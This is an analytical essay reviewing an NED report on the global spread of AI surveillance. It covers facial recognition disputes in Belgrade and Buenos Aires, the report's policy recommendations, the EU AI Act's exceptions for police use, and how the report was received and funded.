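RFE/RL saw dozens of fines, sent to protesters by post, which stated that the police had identified them from video footage. Some recipients said that no officer had checked their identity at the protests. The ministry denied using facial recognition. Officers could have recognised well-known activists by eye or compared photographs by hand, so the fines don't establish whether the police used software to identify people.

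Serbia counts as having AI surveillance in Feldstein's yes-or-no index whether or not its police have facial recognition software, because networked Huawei cameras and a police command centre are enough for a safe city. Its entry for facial recognition depends on what counts as having it. Cameras capable of the task were in place by 2019. The ministry's statements in 2022 suggested that the police had no software to go with them, but newer evidence suggests that they did. Whether they run it on live footage is still unknown. A researcher who relied on the ministry would have entered "no". The right entry was probably "yes", although the vendor's publicity was a poor reason to choose it.

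Other Serbian public bodies have openly gone further. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) and local media found that Novi Sad's transport company had put cameras on 200 buses and linked them to software that can recognise faces and store up to a million profiles, according to *BIRN*, the Serbian weekly Vreme's account of the investigation. Privacy International's *Serbia's Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns* reports that BIRN later found that public institutions had bought thousands of surveillance devices over five years, many for schools and hospitals.

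### Ferreyra's research in Argentina

Local authorities in Argentina also withheld information from the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC). Some rejected its requests on grounds of trade secrecy or public security, and others never replied, according to Ferreyra in *Overcoming Obstacles to Surveillance Research*. Argentina has an access to information law with penalties for officials who ignore it, but Ferreyra considers the legal proceedings too slow to be useful.

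ADC's *#ConMiCaraNo* (2019) reports that the city of Buenos Aires answered some of the group's questions that year about its new facial recognition system, including questions about the system's legal basis and purpose. For Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), researchers sent four requests to the national and city governments and also received mostly partial answers. The national government cited national security as the reason for some of the gaps.

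ADC also emailed the companies but got few replies. Officials tend to buy from a local supplier, so the manufacturer's name may never appear in a contract. In Buenos Aires the supplier was Danaide. ADC learned only from the US technology publication OneZero, in 2020, that the city was allegedly using a Russian company's software. The company was reportedly NtechLab, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires's facial recognition system to be examined by court*. NtechLab's co-founder named both Argentina and Serbia in the *Forbes* interview, which supports that account.

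Using a reseller makes it harder to identify a product's maker and to examine the product. In 2025 the contractor said it could give no information about the Buenos Aires system because it only held a commercial licence for another company's product, according to *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026).

As in Belgrade, advertising provided some of the missing information. NEC had published a brochure about Tigre, a town near Buenos Aires that it had supplied with cameras, licence plate readers and facial recognition. A company has little reason to invent a named customer, so a brochure like this is decent evidence of a sale, but much weaker evidence of how well the system works or how often anyone uses it.

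Ferreyra draws four lessons for other campaigners:

1. Form coalitions. Digital rights activists and journalists told ADC how companies active in Argentina had behaved in other parts of the world.
2. Work with sympathetic journalists. OneZero's article on the Russian software is his best example, though he warns that most Argentine media present surveillance as the answer to crime.
3. Involve international organisations. The Argentine government took child suspects' personal data out of a public database after Human Rights Watch wrote to the president about it.
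4. Describe concrete harms. People who worry about crime may not respond to talk of privacy in general, so he suggests asking whether criminals could steal the biometric data.

Only the third involves a government changing what it did, and deleting records from a website is a much smaller concession than giving up a camera system. The fourth relies on a hypothetical theft. A lawsuit over the Buenos Aires system was already identifying people the system had actually harmed, but Ferreyra does not mention it.

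### The lawsuit over the Buenos Aires system

Buenos Aires introduced the system in 2019 to find fugitives. It took names from the national list of wanted people (CONARC) and used their identity numbers to fetch biometric data from the national population registry. It then loaded the data into the recognition software, which sent an alert when footage from a street camera matched. Abel reports that the process ran automatically and without monitoring, and that the list contained errors a person would have spotted easily. Biometric Update cites a *Wired* investigation that linked 140 database errors to police checks or arrests.

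The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a digital rights group, sued the city in 2020 using an amparo, a fast procedure for protecting basic rights. The Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), a human rights organisation, joined the case. A lower court refused to suspend the system, but ODIA won its appeal and the case went to the judge Roberto Gallardo, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). Gallardo ordered the suspension in April 2022, after the arrest of a woman who should not have been on the list.

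The city had already stopped using the system by then, so Gallardo's order prevented a restart. Amnesty International dates the system's operation to 2019 and 2020, and the city told the court that the system was off.

He also had the monitoring centre inspected, then asked for the list of wanted people and for the registry's record of whose data it had sent to the city. These orders revealed what information requests had not. The city had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023). The wanted list held fewer than 40,000 names, and the city has only about 3 million residents.

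ODIA's president, Tomás Pomar, told Abel that the 10 million queries did not specify what the data were for, so some may have had nothing to do with the cameras. The evidence about the recognition software itself is stronger. Amnesty International reports that experts confirmed the city had loaded 15,459 people who were not on the wanted list, although the law allowed searches only for people on that list or named in a court order.

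The city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case in July 2022, just after the expert report arrived. His successor, Elena Liberatori, still ruled in September that the city had implemented the system unconstitutionally. An appeals court upheld the ruling in April 2023, though neither court banned facial recognition itself. The appeals court set three conditions for restarting the system: working oversight bodies, an investigation into whether it affects some groups more than others, and public information about how it operates.

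Those conditions kept the system off for years. In February 2024 a court extended the suspension because the parties had not agreed on how to audit the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The simplest audit would compare the system's inputs with its outputs and look for bias. A deeper one would examine how the data is handled, and the deepest would test each part of the software separately, which is difficult when the contractor does not own the software.

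The suspension was still in force when Amnesty International finished its report, published in August 2026. By early October a court had lifted it on the condition that the system can be audited, and had barred the contractor from training its own AI on the city's footage. Abel writes that the parties were still discussing which audit to carry out, so the city had not yet met the condition. The city also wanted a new supplier, and had reportedly already hired Clearview AI, a US company. Under the new arrangement, judges would request each search, and the software would no longer take names automatically from the list.

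The lawsuit did little to slow surveillance elsewhere. According to *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025), similar systems spread in several provinces while the capital's was suspended. The national security ministry bought a licence for Clearview's software. The city added cameras and refused to disclose their locations, so in October 2025 Amnesty International and local groups used Google Street View images to map those within eight blocks of Congress, much as SHARE's volunteers had done in Belgrade.

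### Which tactics worked

Campaigners in both countries cheaply obtained facts that officials had withheld, using company publicity, journalists and volunteers. Companies can take down web pages once they notice the attention, so campaigners need to archive those pages first. These methods are much better at revealing what was purchased than how it is used. It took a judge who could order the registry to open its records to find the 15,459 people, who would not have turned up in any brochure or street map. Ferreyra's pessimism about legal proceedings therefore looks too broad, though he was right that they are slow, since the main ruling came two years after ODIA sued.

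Campaigners elsewhere could copy SHARE's map and stickers, but not the circumstances that helped in Serbia. The most visible success there depended on there being a bill. The ministry could buy and install cameras without a vote, and three years of campaigning did not stop it. A bill has a published text and a consultation deadline, and it gave foreign politicians something specific to oppose. Serbia is also a candidate for EU membership and would eventually have to adopt EU rules, including the AI Act, so criticism from the European Parliament probably carried more weight there than it would in Argentina.

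Krivokapić's account makes it plausible that the campaign caused the first withdrawal, mainly because the government backed down so quickly. But he cites no official who gave that reason, and the ministry may have had others. The second withdrawal strengthens his case, since two withdrawals under similar protest are less likely to be a coincidence. BIRN's journalists also credit public pressure.

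Even so, if the anonymous source is right, the ministry kept its facial recognition software when it withdrew the bill and lost only the legal cover for it. The lack of a law still has some value, because it lets the data protection commissioner object to new purchases. Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan* reports that the commissioner did so in 2022, when the ministry sought Griffeye, a Swedish program for searching images. According to The Geopost, the ministry bought it anyway.

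The evidence that campaigning made a difference is stronger in Buenos Aires, where it does not depend on the campaigners' own account. ODIA asked for a suspension, a judge ordered one, and higher courts set the terms for ending it. Similar systems have spread in the provinces, which also suggests that the capital would have restarted its own without the lawsuit, although provincial governments differ from the city in many other ways. ODIA was somewhat lucky to draw a judge willing to send for the registry's records.

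The Forum also chose both essayists because they had something to report, and groups whose campaigns achieved nothing are seldom invited. Ferreyra's lessons are sensible advice from an experienced researcher, but nobody has compared campaigns that followed them with campaigns that did not. The ministry's internal papers from September 2021 would be more informative about Belgrade than any further account from the campaigners.

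## What the report recommended and how it was received

Several of the NED report's recommendations would make governments disclose the kind of facts that campaigners in Belgrade and Buenos Aires had to uncover themselves. Most of these recommendations come at the end of Feldstein's essay.

### Recommendations to governments and companies

Feldstein wants governments to require regular risk assessment reports from agencies that use AI. He also wants agencies to assess the effect on human rights before a specific use, such as flying police drones over a protest. He asks for limits on how governments use records from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. National task forces or similar bodies would review the effects of surveillance over time. Campaigners and outside experts would help write the rules from the start.

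The Belgrade case suggests that an impact assessment does little by itself. Serbia's interior ministry wrote one and went on installing cameras despite legal objections to the assessment. Feldstein doesn't say who could reject a poor assessment or stop a project because of it. The oversight bodies he proposes would evaluate and advise, but he gives them no power to forbid anything.

Feldstein writes that companies are "obligated" to check their conduct against the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and deal with any harm they are involved in. However, the principles are not legally binding, and he introduces this part of the essay as a list of voluntary steps. He also supports Privacy International's proposal to write transparency, oversight and redress into contracts between governments and suppliers. Such terms would have helped Ferreyra, whose requests for information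 some Argentine officials refused on grounds of trade secrecy. Feldstein cites the backlash against Sandvine, a Canadian internet firm, over its dealings in Belarus as an example of public pressure on a company.

He makes no specific recommendation about exports, although he documents sales by companies in democracies to authoritarian governments. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, Olvera (2024) suggests export controls and investment screening. Martin Beraja, who co-wrote the study of trade in surveillance AI, told Olvera that such measures must have real consequences for repressive leaders. Symbolic measures have little effect on a government that trades little with the countries imposing them.

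Feldstein's recommendations to democracies as a group concern who writes the international rules. Chinese regulators were already drafting rules on online algorithms and AI ethics, and he feared that their growing influence would push human rights to the margins. He wanted democracies to define their own norms, form coalitions and give ordinary citizens more say. He thought citizens didn't need to know how a system works as long as they could judge what it does to people.

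This assumes that governments take their norms from other countries' laws, but they may also take them from the products they buy. *Emerging Global Challenges to Democracy*, a National Endowment for Democracy brief for the 2023 Summit for Democracy, argues that the popularity of Huawei's safe cities lets Beijing influence norms in practice. If that is right, the equipment and training that a police force in Pakistan gets from its supplier will influence it more than a European law will.

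### A permanent body for surveillance

Feldstein's most distinctive proposal is a permanent organisation of governments, companies and civil society groups that would work only on surveillance. He argues that existing institutions such as the OECD's AI Policy Observatory cover AI in general, and that human rights bodies take up AI surveillance only occasionally. The new body would develop norms, sponsor research and devise legal frameworks. It would also bring digital rights activists together with software engineers while a product is still being designed. He bases the idea partly on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and campaigners discuss free expression and privacy.

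Members would need "demonstrably strong records" on surveillance. Feldstein says this would in effect bar governments like those of Egypt and Pakistan, as well as companies like Clearview AI and NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware. He wants to avoid the problem at the UN Human Rights Council, where autocracies with appalling records regularly win seats.

He doesn't say who would judge the records, or by what standard. This is a serious gap, because his own essay gives reasons to doubt several likely founders. US law enforcement agencies are among the biggest clients of Clearview and the data brokers, so the body might exclude these companies but admit the United States. Israel's military uses facial recognition to monitor Palestinians. In France, the mayor of Marseille has started a predictive policing project. None of these three countries is among his examples of governments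 that would be barred.

A strict membership test would leave out some of the largest democracies and many of the swing states, while a loose one would let in countries he wants to exclude. It might work better to ask members for specific commitments, such as publishing every surveillance contract, and to expel those that break them, because outsiders could check those commitments much more easily than a government's overall record.

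Nothing quite like this body seems to exist. The closest is the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom. In 2022, Feldstein found its attention to surveillance too ad hoc. Nine months after his essay, the coalition's 36 members agreed on the *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023).

The principles address three kinds of misuse, including one close to Feldstein's subject, the pairing of advanced video surveillance with AI to identify and monitor people persistently "without an appropriate legal basis". Under them, governments should keep logs, make procurement policies transparent, give people a remedy and routinely evaluate systems for discriminatory effects. But the principles are voluntary, let practice vary with national law, and create no body to check whether governments follow them. The legal-basis wording also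 leaves room for a government to pass a permissive law, as Serbia's interior ministry twice tried to do. Civil society has no formal role, although the principles encourage governments to consider its feedback.

Eight more countries helped develop the text through the second Summit for Democracy, according to ICNL's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies*. Six of them are on Feldstein's list of swing states: Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Ecuador, Kosovo and North Macedonia. A document with no penalties attracts such countries more easily than a group with entry requirements, though it also requires much less of them. The United States and France belong to the coalition despite the practices Feldstein criticises.

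### The forecast about the EU AI Act

In May 2022 the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Feldstein noted that some groups wanted it to ban whole categories of technology, such as biometric surveillance. He thought "court authorization requirements or limits on data retention" were more likely.

The final Act contains a ban with exceptions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. The Act forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes:

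- They may search for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
- They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack.
- They may locate or identify suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for these purposes, the police need a national law that allows the practice. The rules are looser for searches of recorded images.

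| | Live facial recognition | Searches of recorded images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic rule | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed as a "high-risk" use |
| Who must approve | A court or independent authority | A court or an authority whose decisions a court can review |
| When police must ask | Beforehand, or within 24 hours if urgent | Beforehand, or within 48 hours |
| Searches exempt from approval | None | First identification of a potential suspect from objective facts |
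| If approval is refused | Stop and delete the data | Stop and delete the data |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

Feldstein was right about authorisation, the main control on both kinds of search, but less right about data retention, since these provisions require deletion only after a refusal and set no general time limit.

He also underestimated how much the Act would ban outright. It prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, which is how Clearview got its photographs, and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It also bans software that infers a person's race from biometric data, one of his main worries about China, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired police data. Emotion recognition was another of his worries, but the Act bans it only in workplaces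 and schools, which does not stop the police from using it.

The forecast was fairly safe, because the European Commission's 2021 draft already combined a ban on live use with exceptions and prior authorisation. But it could still have proved wrong. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban without exceptions, and accepted exceptions only in negotiations with the member states.

Governments have begun to use the exceptions. Sweden's law took effect on 1 July 2026 and closely follows the Act's three purposes, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. A prosecutor can grant the permit, which is a weaker safeguard than the court authorisation Feldstein had in mind. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* counts Sweden among a growing number of European states that allow police use. The Commission's non-binding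 guidelines still rule out live searches for a shoplifter, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

A dispute over Hungary concerns the difference between live and later searches. EDRi's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* describes a system that automatically compares still images, such as those from street cameras, with a government database. Police can use it in proceedings over minor infractions. EDRi argues that the police's direct connection to the database makes identification fast enough to count as real-time, which would make it illegal under the Act. If a court disagreed, the looser rules for recorded images would apply.

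Those rules are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The package also delayed the Act's general requirement that public bodies assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems, which is much like one of Feldstein's recommendations.

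The Act has limited reach beyond Europe. EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export AI systems prohibited within the EU. A European firm could therefore sell the government of a swing state a system it may not sell at home, which makes the Act a weaker counterweight to China than Feldstein hoped.

### The Council of Europe and the United States

Feldstein's other European hope was the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU. It opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join are meant to consider whether some uses need a ban, but the convention names none, and it lets them exempt activities that protect national security. Governments often justify surveillance on those grounds, so the convention is likely to restrain them less than the AI Act does.

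The White House published its AI "bill of rights" in October 2022 as non-binding guidance. In 2024, the Biden administration told federal agencies to assess the impact of AI uses such as facial recognition. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in April 2025 but kept an assessment requirement for "high-impact" AI. That requirement is close to what Feldstein recommended, but it applies only to federal agencies, while many of his American examples involve local police.

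US leadership abroad has weakened more clearly. *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (Feldstein, Basu and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter urging the United States to return to "digital solidarity", its earlier policy of working with allies on technology. In 2022 Feldstein could reasonably assume that the country would take part in a coalition of democracies.

### Who used the report

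Most of the attention the report received came from NED itself. NED's blog, Democracy Digest, summarised it without criticism. *Digital Directions* (National Endowment for Democracy, 2022), the Forum's newsletter, carried a summary by Feldstein and invited readers to discuss the report at a happy hour in Washington. The event's co-hosts included the National Democratic Institute and the International Republican Institute, which both receive much of their money from NED.

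NED's 2023 brief reused the main figure less carefully than Feldstein had. It stated that "AI-powered surveillance tools such as facial recognition cameras" had spread to at least 97 countries, but Feldstein found facial recognition in only 78 of them.

Two websites that collect material for people in public policy and philanthropy also posted the report. The Living Library's post, *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, and Giving Compass's post both reproduced NED's description and added little.

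The report seems to have few independent citations. Writers outside NED who use Feldstein's work tend to cite the 2019 paper instead. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which came out three months after the report, quotes his Carnegie research on how quickly the technology was spreading. Olvera interviewed him in 2024 but still used the 2019 index, writing that 56 countries "now" had safe cities, although the 2022 figure was 64.

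Published criticism of the report is just as hard to find. IPVM objected to the 2019 index, but nobody seems to have checked the 2022 version in a similar way. The lack of criticism is not evidence that the report is sound, since few independent readers seem to have examined it closely. The report may have influenced officials who never cited it, for instance through the 2023 summit, but there is no direct evidence of this.

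### The publisher's interest

China's foreign ministry published a long attack on NED in May 2022, a month before the report appeared, and another in August 2024. The ministry portrays NED as an arm of the US government that finances subversion in other countries. Some Western critics also question whether an organisation funded by Congress can count as non-governmental.

These objections don't show that Feldstein's figures are wrong. The index began at Carnegie, and anyone can check its sources, as IPVM did. Two anonymous reviewers also read the essay. But a publisher with a stake in the subject can influence which questions a report covers. NED regards China as a leading threat to democracy, and a call for democracies to write the rules before Beijing does fits its mission.

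The report criticises democracies more than anti-Chinese advocacy would need to. Its main figure shows that most countries with AI surveillance are democracies. Feldstein criticises the Israeli and French programmes and US public agencies' wide use of Clearview, and he quotes a researcher who found "virtually no controls" on American data brokers. His proposed limits on government use of brokers' data would directly affect US agencies. This is good evidence that he was free to criticise the country that paid for the report, though his criticism of China is longer and more detailed.

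The two case studies raise a narrower concern, because NED gives grants to groups like the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles and SHARE Foundation, and the report's acknowledgements don't disclose whether either had received one. A grant would not discredit their accounts, and other sources confirm much of what they describe, but the report should have included this information either way.

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, blocked the Treasury's payments to NED. The Forum suspended operations on 1 March. The dispute is evidence against the idea that NED simply does what the White House wants, but it confirms how heavily NED depends on federal money.

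The report also lost its main promoter as a result. The report by Feldstein and the two campaigners had launched a Forum series on technology and transparency, which the Forum followed with work on smart cities, including a Huawei project in Mauritius. USAGM's *China's AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns* covered a later Forum report on China's use of data to suppress dissent. USAGM is the US government's international broadcasting agency, so this publicity came from another body that Washington funds.
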